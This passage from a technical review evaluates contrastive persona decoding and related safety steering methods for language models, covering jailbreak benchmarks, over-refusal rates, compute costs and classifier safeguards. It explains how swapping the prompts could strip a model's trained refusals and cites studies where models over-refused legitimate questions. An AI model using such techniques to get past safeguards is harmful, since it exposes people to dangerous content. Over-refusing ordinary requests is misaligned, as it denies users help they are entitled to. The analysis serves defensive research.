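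But the starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied safely to only 54.8% of the plain harmful questions, while in Zhang and colleagues' test the same model failed about once in 300 requests. Qi and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B refused more than 99% of malicious requests. SafeEdit's questions may be harder, the classifier may be stricter, or the model may not have received its usual chat format. The other two tests left less than one percentage point to gain, so users are unlikely to see anything like the 38-point gain reported on plain questions.

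The safety results also have no baseline with the positive prompt alone. In a different part of the study, prompting without steering did about as well as PromptCD on the Llama models. Bi and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and measured how often the answers followed the passage. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Llama 2 followed the passage 43% of the time without special prompting, 75% with the better of two existing prompting methods and 76% with PromptCD. Llama 3 followed it 74% of the time with the better prompting method and 73% with PromptCD. However, steering added about 13 points for Mistral and 8 for Qwen.

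An experiment with different contrast strengths suggests that the positive prompt may also have caused much of the improvement in safety. Averaged over SafeEdit's four generalisation tests, which include the harmful questions alone and new combinations of questions and attacks, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 41% without PromptCD. With PromptCD, it scored 83% at a strength of 0.2, 90% at 0.5 and 85% at 0.8, so most of the gain was present at the weakest setting. We would expect this if the positive prompt caused most of the improvement, because that prompt has its full effect at every strength. But even a weak subtraction may turn many replies into refusals, so the experiment doesn't prove that the prompt was responsible.

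PromptCD's result for Qwen also conflicts with an earlier one. ROSE stopped only 6% of otherwise successful jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B, while PromptCD removed 71% of the failures on SafeEdit. The two tests used different attacks, prompts and judges, and only PromptCD had the filter, so it's hard to know which difference explains the gap. The disagreement still makes it less likely that Qwen models simply ignore system prompts.

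The filter makes a large difference to answer quality. Bi and colleagues checked whether replies to Natural Questions contained either the answer in the passage or the one the model had learned in training. Llama 2's replies did so 79% of the time without steering, 78% with PromptCD and 31% with PromptCD without the filter. Removing the filter lowered the rate by 27 to 42 percentage points for the other three models.

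Halving the subtraction doesn't prevent this damage. At α = 0.5, a nonsense token can outscore one that both prompts make nearly certain if its probability under the positive prompt exceeds the square root of its probability under the negative one. For example, a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the positive prompt would outscore the near-certain token if its probability under the negative prompt were below one in a trillion. ACD, like ROSE, has no filter. A judge that checks only for harm could count the nonsense as a safe reply.

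The same approach extends to several goals at once. Fu et al. (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, wrote an expert prompt and an adversarial prompt for each goal and combined the contrasts, so that a developer could adjust the balance between goals without retraining. For an assistant that already refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, small adjustments between safety and helpfulness may be more useful than another general push towards refusal.

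## Does steering damage helpfulness or weaken trained defences?

Steering can make a model less helpful, particularly at high contrast strengths. In one study of five models, every model refused more legitimate questions when steered, and four followed formatting instructions less accurately at the highest strength. The effect on trained defences depends on the direction of steering. Steering models to refuse less has made them easier to jailbreak, even when they still refused most ordinary harmful requests. But the main evidence for this comes from steering internal activations, and it applies only partly to steering logits.

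### Refusing legitimate questions

Dong and colleagues wanted models to follow their system prompts more closely, and safety was not their main aim. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B. They used a system prompt written for each task as the wanted persona and a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", as the negative one. They compared γ (which their paper calls α) values of 0, 1 and 2, and decoded greedily.

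Steering strengthened the requested personas. In a test that uses short statements to shift a model's views on politics, ethics and risk, Qwen-2.5-7B's steerability score rose from 0.60 to 0.73 at γ = 2. When Qwen-2.5-14B wrote as people of different ages, it missed the right reading level by an average of 3.4 school grades without steering and 1.8 with it.

The damage is clearest in OffTopicEval, where the models played specialists in 21 fields. The test measures how many legitimate questions a model accepts and how many plain and trick off-topic questions it refuses. Each cell below gives the results for γ = 0, 1 and 2.

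| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Trick questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% → 36.5% → 25.1% | 65.5% → 76.2% → 86.0% | 35.1% → 43.8% → 62.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8% → 83.8% → 75.0% | 33.1% → 46.5% → 59.2% | 44.7% → 56.5% → 67.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4% → 79.9% → 73.1% | 51.9% → 61.3% → 78.6% | 17.7% → 36.9% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% → 72.5% → 43.9% | 17.9% → 60.6% → 80.7% | 1.4% → 15.4% → 30.4% |
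| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3% → 66.0% → 61.0% | 50.3% → 75.5% → 77.2% | 13.5% → 22.5% → 29.9% |

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, acceptance of legitimate questions fell in every model with each increase in γ, and by γ = 2 it had dropped by an average of 27 points. Llama wrongly refused about 1 in 100 legitimate questions without steering and 56 in 100 at γ = 2. These results contradict their statement that acceptance "remains stable or even increases" as γ rises. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that this version of the method often works by refusing too much.

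A model that became more reluctant to answer anything would also refuse more off-topic questions. To check whether steering did more than that, we can measure the gap between the share of legitimate questions a model accepted and the share of plain off-topic questions it accepted. Llama's gap was 17 points without steering, 33 at γ = 1 and 25 at γ = 2, so moderate steering made it better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, and stronger steering undid about half of that improvement. Qwen-2.5-14B's gap kept growing, from 22 points to 30 and then 34. Qwen-2.5-7B's gap shrank from 19 points to 11, so it mainly became more reluctant.

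The benchmark's overall score understates this loss of helpfulness. It is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate for plain and trick questions. A harmonic mean stays low when either number is low, so a gain in a very low refusal rate can outweigh a large drop in acceptance. Llama scored 49.9 at γ = 1 and 49.0 at γ = 2, although at the higher strength its refusal rate for legitimate questions was 29 percentage points higher. It also refused legitimate questions almost twice as often as trick ones.

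The refusal margin offers a possible explanation. Suppose a legitimate question has a margin of −2 under the specialist prompt and −5 under the default prompt, so both personas would answer it. At γ = 1, the steered margin is −2 + (−2 + 5) = 1, so greedy decoding refuses. A specialist prompt that asks for some refusals may slightly raise the margin on every question, and steering amplifies that increase along with the useful part of the difference between the personas.

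### A more specific negative persona

Dong and colleagues avoided most of this over-refusal by subtracting the "overly helpful" assistant instead of the default one. The table compares unsteered models with models steered this way at γ = 3, the highest strength they tried.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Trick questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% → 78.4% | 65.5% → 53.4% | 35.1% → 26.5% |
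| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8% → 93.8% | 33.1% → 50.4% | 44.7% → 34.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4% → 93.6% | 51.9% → 67.0% | 17.7% → 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% → 96.2% | 17.9% → 62.8% | 1.4% → 4.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3% → 94.4% | 50.3% → 54.6% | 13.5% → 12.7% |

The gap in refusal rates between legitimate and plain off-topic questions widened in all five models. Llama's refusals of off-topic questions rose by 45 points, matching the figure in the paper's abstract, while its acceptance of legitimate questions fell by less than 3 points. Subtracting the default assistant gave a much worse trade-off.

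On trick questions, however, four of the five models did worse with steering than without it. All five refused fewer of these questions with the more specific persona than with the default persona at γ = 1, although Dong and colleagues describe them as a particular strength of the more specific persona. A reversed safety prompt could have the same weakness. Subtracting an assistant that openly ignores all rules might help with blatant requests but do little for disguised ones, so a developer would need to test both.

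### Instruction following and maths

Steering also affected tasks unrelated to refusing. The table shows strict accuracy on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions, and accuracy on maths problems when the system prompt described a strong student. Each cell again gives the results for γ = 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Formatting instructions followed | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8% → 65.0% → 60.3% | 91.0% → 89.5% → 83.0% |
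| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% → 68.0% → 61.0% | 92.5% → 90.0% → 75.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3% → 70.4% → 65.6% | 95.0% → 96.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% → 80.3% → 76.7% | 83.5% → 75.5% → 65.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% → 81.5% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 88.0% → 81.5% |

Steering at γ = 1 raised IFEval scores by an average of 3.1 points. A heading in the paper gives 5.2, which doesn't match its results. More than half of the total gain came from Llama. At γ = 2, the average score was 2.4 points below the unsteered level.

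The gain also depends on how well the system prompt is written. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same constraints in five wordings. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 64% without steering and from 65% to 69% at γ = 1. The wording that worked best without steering gained only 1.2 points, while one of the worst gained almost 12. Steering can therefore make up for a poor prompt, but a developer could get some of the same improvement by rewriting it.

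The maths results show a clearer loss. A strong student and a helpful assistant should both give the right answer, so the difference between their logits contains little that helps solve the problem. Amplifying that difference lowered scores by an average of 2.3 points at γ = 1 and 12.5 at γ = 2. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a γ between 0.5 and 1, which corresponds to an α between 0.33 and 0.5. ROSE usually uses α = 0.5 for written answers, which is the top of that range.

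Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE did not reduce general ability. It raised AlpacaEval scores from 37.3% to 43.2% for Alpaca-7B and from 48.2% to 52.8% for Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues tested ACD on 100 instructions each from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. They saw little or no loss in two uncensored models, but Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%.

None of those five models had preference training. The AlpacaEval test on newer chat models is more relevant to preference-trained assistants. ROSE won under 3% of comparisons in that test, although a faulty implementation may explain the result.

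### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Because safety steering pushes towards refusal, its most likely side effect is over-refusal. XSTest is well suited to measuring this, since 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless. Zhong and colleagues describe both sets of prompts but report results only for the 200 unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues ran no over-refusal test. ACD's training objective includes a term for answering harmless instructions, which should limit the problem, but their results don't show how well it works when a harmless request sounds alarming.

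Trained assistants already refuse many harmless requests that sound alarming. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured this in four chat models before steering them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84% of the harmless but alarming prompts in PHTest, but only 43% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench, a similar test. It replied safely to 97% of plain harmful requests. A further push towards refusal could therefore prevent at most 3 harmful replies per 100 harmful requests, but could turn many more answers to harmless prompts into refusals.

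Steering also strongly affects borderline harmless requests. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and the refusal margin is −1 under the safe prompt and −4 under the reversed one. With α = 0.5 the steered margin is −1 + 2 = 1, so under greedy decoding the model wrongly refuses a request it would have answered without steering. The same shift would correct a mistake if the request were dangerous and had the same two margins.

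In most services, harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. If steering cuts the failure rate on those from 2% to 1%, it prevents one harmful reply. If it also makes the assistant refuse an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, about 50 people don't get the help they asked for. That trade might be worth making if the prevented reply would have been about a biological weapon, but not if it would have been a rude joke.

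An increase of half a point would be hard to detect. With 250 harmless prompts in each condition, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 12%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take roughly 1,050 prompts per condition.

The safe prompt can also cause over-refusal by itself, as it did for Llama-2-7B-chat in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A fair test would measure the assistant's over-refusal with no safe prompt, with the prompt alone, and with both the prompt and steering.

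### The same dial can remove refusals

Dong and colleagues mostly subtracted the assistant persona that safety steering strengthens. Anyone who controls both prompts can suppress trained caution the same way, just by swapping the safe and reversed prompts.

In the earlier table of refusal margins, the well-trained model has a margin of 6 under the safe prompt and −1 under the reversed one. Swapping the prompts with γ = 1 changes the margin to −1 + (−1 − 6) = −8, and the refusal rate falls from 99.75% under the safe prompt to about 0.03%. The reversed prompt alone would lower it to 27%.

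Swapping the prompts could make a model comply even if it usually refuses under the reversed prompt alone. Suppose the margin is 2 under the reversed prompt and 6 under the other. The reversed prompt alone still gives an 88% refusal rate, but swapped steering at γ = 1 produces a margin of −2 and a refusal rate of 12%. If a model already refuses reliably, steering can lower its refusal rate much more than it can raise it.

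These margins are invented. Dong and colleagues did not test harmful requests or jailbreaks, but they cite earlier work that used contrastive decoding for jailbreaking. Experiments by Shi, Qi and their colleagues also showed that subtracting a cautious persona removes some justified refusals.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to bypass safety guardrails. They argue that it only amplifies instructions already in the system prompt, and that content filters still work alongside it. The first argument is not very reassuring, because an attacker would want to amplify instructions that the model otherwise wouldn't follow. The second is stronger, and the team recommends both filters and access controls for public services.

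A company that offers a steered model to others should therefore set γ and the negative prompt itself. If customers could choose both, they could subtract the assistant persona that refuses requests. The company might still let customers strengthen a persona up to a fixed limit, for instance to make a tutor or game character more convincing. Strengthening a persona also moves the model away from the one that training made cautious, so the company would need to repeat its safety tests at the highest strength it allows.

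### Jailbreaks after steering towards compliance

Goyal and Daumé studied the effects of steering a trained model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Their methods change activations, the internal numbers a model computes before its logits. In the simplest method, they averaged the activations for examples of answering and for examples of refusing, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs pushes the model towards answering.

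They tested five such methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Four of the methods add a vector but learn it in different ways. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, finds a direction linked to unnecessary refusals, subtracts the part that overlaps with justified ones, and removes the remaining direction from the activations. They used 256 training examples and included harmful requests paired with refusals so that the steered models would keep refusing them.

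To test the result, Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 jailbreak prompts before each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 attacks. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified the replies. The table gives the percentage of safe replies without steering and the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change with steering |
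|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 points | 55% | −30 to −19 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 points | 60% | −18 to −5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 points | 92% | −15 to −8 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 points | 60% | −16 to −10 points |

Safety under jailbreak fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé report that Llama-3.1-8B's robustness dropped by 35% to 55% relative to its starting score of 55%. In absolute terms, its failure rate rose from 45% to between 64% and 75%.

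Llama-3.2-3B failed 8% of the time before steering and 16% to 23% afterwards. Its failure rate at least doubled, and nearly tripled with one method, although a loss of at most 15 points makes it seem less affected.

Safety on plain harmful requests held up better, though one method raised Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate on them from 3% to 13%. Three others raised it to 6% or 7%, changes that Goyal and Daumé treat as not statistically significant. However, a test of this size could easily miss a doubling when the starting rate is so low.

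All five steering methods made all four models more helpful, raising compliance with PHTest's harmless prompts by 4 to 32 points. In general, the methods that raised compliance most also weakened resistance to jailbreaks more. Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples made little difference. When these refusals were left out, the four methods that could run with or without them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety under jailbreak by 27 to 32 points.

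To find out why, Goyal and Daumé compared activations for different kinds of request. Harmful requests that began with a jailbreak produced activations close to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. The comparison reduced thousands of numbers to a two-dimensional chart, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

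Another experiment suggests the problem isn't specific to refusals. The team steered models to rely more on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models answered about as well as before when given no passage, but became much worse at ignoring an irrelevant one. With an irrelevant passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%.

### How much of this applies to logits?

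Contrastive persona decoding won't necessarily cause losses of the same size. Goyal and Daumé changed activations at a chosen layer and token position, usually by adding the same vector for every request. Contrastive decoding instead computes a new difference between the two personas at every token, without changing the activations. That difference can respond to a harmful reply while the model is generating it, even if the request looked harmless.

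The direction of steering matters even more. Their methods pushed models to comply, while ROSE, ACD and PromptCD push them to refuse. If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, a push towards compliance makes the attack more likely to succeed. A push towards refusal may be too weak to stop the attack, but there is no obvious reason for it to help the attack succeed. Consistent with this, safety steering usually increased jailbreak resistance. The exceptions, such as three drops for Qwen2.5-7B with ROSE, are too small to suggest a general loss.

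But contrastive decoding can also push towards compliance, which makes the comparison much closer. When Qi and colleagues subtracted a cautious persona, XSTest alone would have missed most of the lost refusals. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with the overly helpful persona, gains on plain off-topic questions likewise hid losses on trick ones. Neither experiment used jailbreaks, however.

The risk is greatest when a developer uses more steering to fix a side effect of steering. Suppose safety steering makes an assistant refuse too many harmless questions, and the developer adds a second contrast to reduce those refusals. The second contrast steers the assistant towards compliance, the direction that made Goyal and Daumé's models easier to jailbreak. Lowering γ would be a safer first step, because it weakens the original steering without adding any towards compliance.

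## What does it cost, who can run it, and do other safeguards buy more?

Contrastive persona decoding roughly doubles the computation for every reply, which can halve the number of users a fully loaded server can handle. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly can't use it, because those companies' public interfaces don't provide the logits it needs. Some safeguards that need less computation, such as classifiers that scan a conversation for dangerous content, have stopped more than 90% of attacks in their developers' own tests. But no published experiment seems to compare those classifiers with persona decoding on the same model and attacks.

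### Computation, delay and memory

A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token. For Llama-3.1-8B that is about 16 billion. Persona decoding runs the model under two system prompts, so it needs about 32 billion.

The delay a user notices can grow much less than the amount of computation. To produce each token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which for a single user takes far longer than the arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B's weights occupy about 16 GB, so a GPU that reads 2 TB per second needs 8 milliseconds to fetch them. The arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds at 300 trillion operations per second. If the server processes both branches together, it only has to fetch the weights once for both.

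Each branch also needs its own cache. For every token in the conversation, each layer of the model stores numbers called keys and values, which save the model from processing the whole conversation again at every step. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Each stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, every key or value has 128 numbers, and every number takes two bytes. The cache for one token therefore takes

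2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. A 4,000-token conversation needs about 0.5 GiB in ordinary decoding and about 1 GiB with two branches.

The two branches can't share a cache because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it. Each branch starts with a different system prompt, so the same user message produces different keys and values in each. A server can still compute the cache for each system prompt once and reuse it for every user, but it has to process the conversation twice, once per branch.

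The table shows the estimated effect on a GPU with 80 GB of memory and the speeds given above. These are best-case calculations, not measurements, and assume that every conversation is 4,000 tokens long.

| | Ordinary decoding | Persona decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token, one user | 8.3 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Time to process the conversation before replying | 0.21 s | 0.43 s |
| Conversations that fit in memory | 122 | 61 |
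| Tokens per second for all users, memory full | 3,050 | 1,525 |

With one user, contrastive persona decoding raises the time per token by about 3%. The wait before the first word doubles, because the GPU processes the conversation's tokens together and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each conversation that uses the method takes up as much memory as two ordinary ones, so a server whose memory is full produces half as much text. A company could avoid most of the delay by running the two branches on separate GPUs, but it would pay for twice the hardware.

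There seem to be no published timings of the complete method on a busy server. Results from a nearly idle research machine could suggest that it adds almost nothing to running costs, but a commercial service's costs would probably come closer to doubling.

### The price of one prevented reply

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Without steering, the assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of those, or 10 requests. Steering halves that number, preventing five harmful replies, but the server runs a million extra generations, or 200,000 for each reply prevented.

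If replies average 500 tokens, preventing one harmful reply takes 100 million extra tokens, not counting the second pass over each request. That would cost a host $20 at $0.20 per million tokens, or $500 with a larger model at $5 per million. These prices are invented, but they show that steering a small model needn't be prohibitively expensive, even when harmful replies are rare.

The number of extra generations needed to prevent one harmful reply also depends heavily on how often the assistant fails. If the 1,000 harmful requests were jailbreaks that succeeded half the time, halving the failures would prevent 250 harmful replies. The service would then need only 4,000 extra generations per harmful reply prevented.

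### Steering only the first words

Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to open with agreement, so one way to save computation is to steer only the start of a reply. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) steered only the first two tokens and used ordinary decoding for the rest.

They contrasted two versions of a model instead of two prompts. To make the more cautious version, they collected 36 harmful requests and had the original model answer them. GPT-4 picked out the answers that were effective refusals, and the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on those. For each of the first two tokens, the method considers only tokens that rank highly in both versions, and scores each one by

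p + α(p′ − p),

where p is the token's probability in the original model and p′ its probability in the cautious one. The team set α to 3. Suppose an attack makes the original model give "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 10%. If these are the only two options, "Sorry" wins as soon as the cautious model gives it more than about 23%.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-chat, which was trained with RLHF. Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense only add text to the prompt. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

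| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | In-Context Defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 18% | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAP30 and GPTFuzzer templates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the six attacks | 10.3% | 3.0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Time per token | 1.00× | 1.01× | 1.01× | 1.03× |
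| MT-Bench | 6.38 | not compared | 3.96 | 6.07 |

In the RLHF-trained model, SafeDecoding prevented about 94% of the otherwise successful attacks, lowering the attack success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, and added 3% to the time per token. Self-Reminder prevented 71% with no second model. In-Context Defense prevented all of them but badly damaged ordinary answers. The reminder helped much less on Vicuna, which had no preference training. The six attacks succeeded there 83% of the time on average with no defence, 57% with the reminder and 4% with SafeDecoding. Contrastive decoding therefore improved on a simple reminder by much less in the RLHF-trained model than in Vicuna.

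The success rates come from a keyword test that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4 also rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. For PAIR on Llama 2, the average rating was 1.18 without a defence and 1.14 with SafeDecoding, so most of the attacks counted as stopped had produced little harm without it. GCG's replies were more harmful, averaging 2.48 without a defence, and SafeDecoding reduced that to 1.

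The keyword test can also miss harm, because it looks for refusal phrases and could count a reply as safe when the model refuses and then complies. The steered model did this in 31 of 250 replies (12%), although Xu and colleagues call it rare. A method that steers the whole reply might correct the model when it starts to comply.

Persona decoding could also stop after a few tokens, but this would save less arithmetic in long conversations because the second branch must process the whole conversation before it can score any tokens. With a 100-token request and a 500-token reply, stopping after two tokens avoids about 83% of the extra arithmetic. With a 4,000-token conversation and the same reply, it avoids only about 11%, unless the server has kept the second branch's cache from earlier turns.

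### Steering only suspicious requests

Another way to save computation is to steer only the requests that a filter flags. If the filter flagged 5% of the million requests in the earlier example, including all the harmful ones, steering would need 10,000 extra generations per harmful reply prevented, instead of 200,000. But the requests that get past a model's trained refusals may also be the ones that look least suspicious. If the filter still flagged 5% of requests but missed half of these, steering would prevent half as many harmful replies and need 20,000 extra generations for each.

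*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested selective steering with a contrast close to persona decoding. The wanted model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the unwanted one was an uncensored copy with an unsafe system prompt. Steering every token at α = 1 reduced harmful replies to questions from the BeaverTails dataset from 12.28% to 6.55%. But the quality of answers that had needed no correction, measured as a win rate against GPT-4o, fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. This drop is unsurprising because only the difference between the two models counts at α = 1.

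In the selective version, the server holds back the latest 40 tokens while a guard model checks the text. If the guard finds a problem, the server deletes those tokens and regenerates them with the contrast switched on, up to five times. At the same α, this cut harmful replies by 63%, to 4.57% of replies, compared with a 47% cut for constant steering. It kept a quality score of 49.63.

The guard and the repeated attempts may account for much of the improvement. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing the contrast with a short self-criticism written by the model. Harmful replies fell to 4.53%, almost the same as with contrastive decoding, and the quality score was higher at 55.95. So once the server could find and delete bad text, contrastive decoding was no better than self-criticism.

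Selective steering also makes users wait, for an average of about 58 tokens with the contrast on BeaverTails. That includes the first 40 tokens, which the server always holds back. BeaverTails was designed to provoke harmful answers, so the average in ordinary use would probably be closer to 40.

*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that needs less compute, and it steers activations instead of logits. It builds the filter by finding the directions in which the model's activations vary most across a set of harmful requests. For a new request, the filter measures how much of the activation lies along those directions, and the method steers only if the share is high. A small network then mixes several stored steering vectors to suit the request.

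| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered → steered | Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that failed, average of seven kinds | 49.4% → 98.1% | 20.6% → 99.3% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92.8% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.0% |
| GSM8K maths problems solved | 87% → 89% | 97% → 95% |

The filter was needed to preserve ordinary answers. When Weng and colleagues removed it, Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped to 34%, while its defence against the one jailbreak they retested stayed at 97%. They acknowledge that an attacker could design harmful requests to avoid the filter, but their test did not include such requests.

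*FineSteer* took 40.43 milliseconds per token, compared with 40.38 and 40.49 for two other activation-steering methods. Weng and colleagues describe this overhead as negligible, but the comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so it only shows that the three methods take about the same time. The total overhead is probably small, because changing activations doesn't require a second pass through the model.

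A host could combine such a filter with persona decoding and run the reversed branch only for suspicious requests. That would also spare ordinary users most of the side effects. The combination would need its own test, since a filter that works with one steering method may miss requests where another method could improve the response.

### Who can get the logits?

Persona decoding requires each candidate token's score under both prompts. The scores can be logits or log-probabilities, but they must cover the whole vocabulary, or at least every token that might be chosen.

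A list of the 20 most likely tokens often leaves out the ones that matter most. Suppose that after a harmful request the safe branch gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 3%, while the reversed branch gives them 95% and 0.001%. The reversed branch's top 20 would probably omit "Sorry". But with γ = 1, a token's weight is its safe probability multiplied by the ratio of its safe probability to its reversed probability. "Sorry" gets a weight of 90 and "Sure" about 0.85, so the model refuses.

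Now suppose the program receives only the reversed branch's top 20 tokens, and the last one has a probability of 0.2%. "Sorry" isn't on the list, so its probability could be anything up to 0.2%. If the program uses 0.2%, the weight of "Sorry" falls from 90 to 0.45 and "Sure" wins. Steering should favour the words that a bad persona is least likely to use, but a short list tends to omit them.

The program also has to choose each token itself and add it to both branches. An ordinary API would need one call per token for each branch, or 1,000 calls for a 500-token reply. It would also have to let the customer continue an unfinished reply. If the conversation started at 1,000 tokens and every call resent the whole conversation so far, the customer would submit about 1.25 million input tokens for one answer. Caching could reduce the price but not the number of calls.

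Current APIs rarely offer even the short list. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation describes an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The interface ignores both requests for log-probabilities and the setting that adds a fixed amount to chosen tokens' logits. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding.

OpenAI's reference for its Responses API lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but not every model supports them. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gives a working example that requests the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. According to a GPT-5 series error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them. Both threads are user reports,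 which are weaker evidence than official documentation.

There is less evidence for Google. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked which features worked when using Gemini through OpenAI's format. Someone replied that log-probabilities were not yet supported in that format, but did not address Gemini's own interface.

Model developers and companies that host open-weight models have the access needed to run contrastive persona decoding, and they can hide the reversed prompt from users. They would still need software that keeps the two branches synchronized while serving many people at once. An API customer can write a system prompt and run a separate classifier on the text, but would need the provider to offer steering as a feature.

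### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Anthropic uses separate models called Constitutional Classifiers to detect dangerous requests and replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content about chemical weapons, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the assistant writes it and can stop it midway.

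In an automated test using attacks absent from the training data, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%, a relative reduction of at least 94%. They increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000.

In the team's tests, people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, which would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. None of them found a way to get detailed answers to all ten target questions. The low overhead was therefore measured on a different system from the one people attacked.

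Sharma and colleagues also compared harmlessness training with the classifiers on a sample of prompts from the human attacks. A model without harmlessness training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a model with it did so for 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The attackers had often disguised their questions to get past the prototype's classifiers, so the small effect of training may not apply to more direct requests.

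*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the system so that it needs much less compute. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the assistant has already computed, checks every conversation. It sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads each reply together with the request. Reading the two together also makes it harder for attackers to hide a dangerous answer in code words that look innocent without the request.

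The new system needed 3.5% as much computation as the team's version of the older one. If that version also added about 24% to the computation needed to run the assistant, the new one would add less than 1%, compared with roughly 100% for persona decoding. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The team's version of the older system refused 0.073%, well below the 0.38% from the earlier study that Cunningham and colleagues use as their comparison.

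Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older version. The new rate is lower (0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019), but the difference could be chance because the new system had only one discovery. No one found an attack that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions.

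A linear probe takes little extra compute because it reuses activations the assistant has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A second branch would need about 54 billion, more than 100,000 times as many.

Companies that host open-weight models can't use Anthropic's classifiers, but they can use public ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that several public classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check on a consumer GPU. A probe that shared the assistant's forward pass added 4 milliseconds.

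When the assistant has 8 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads the whole conversation does about as much arithmetic as a reversed branch would, but the classifier adds less delay because it can process many tokens at once. With a 70-billion-parameter assistant, the classifier would add only about 11% to the arithmetic, while a reversed branch would still double it.

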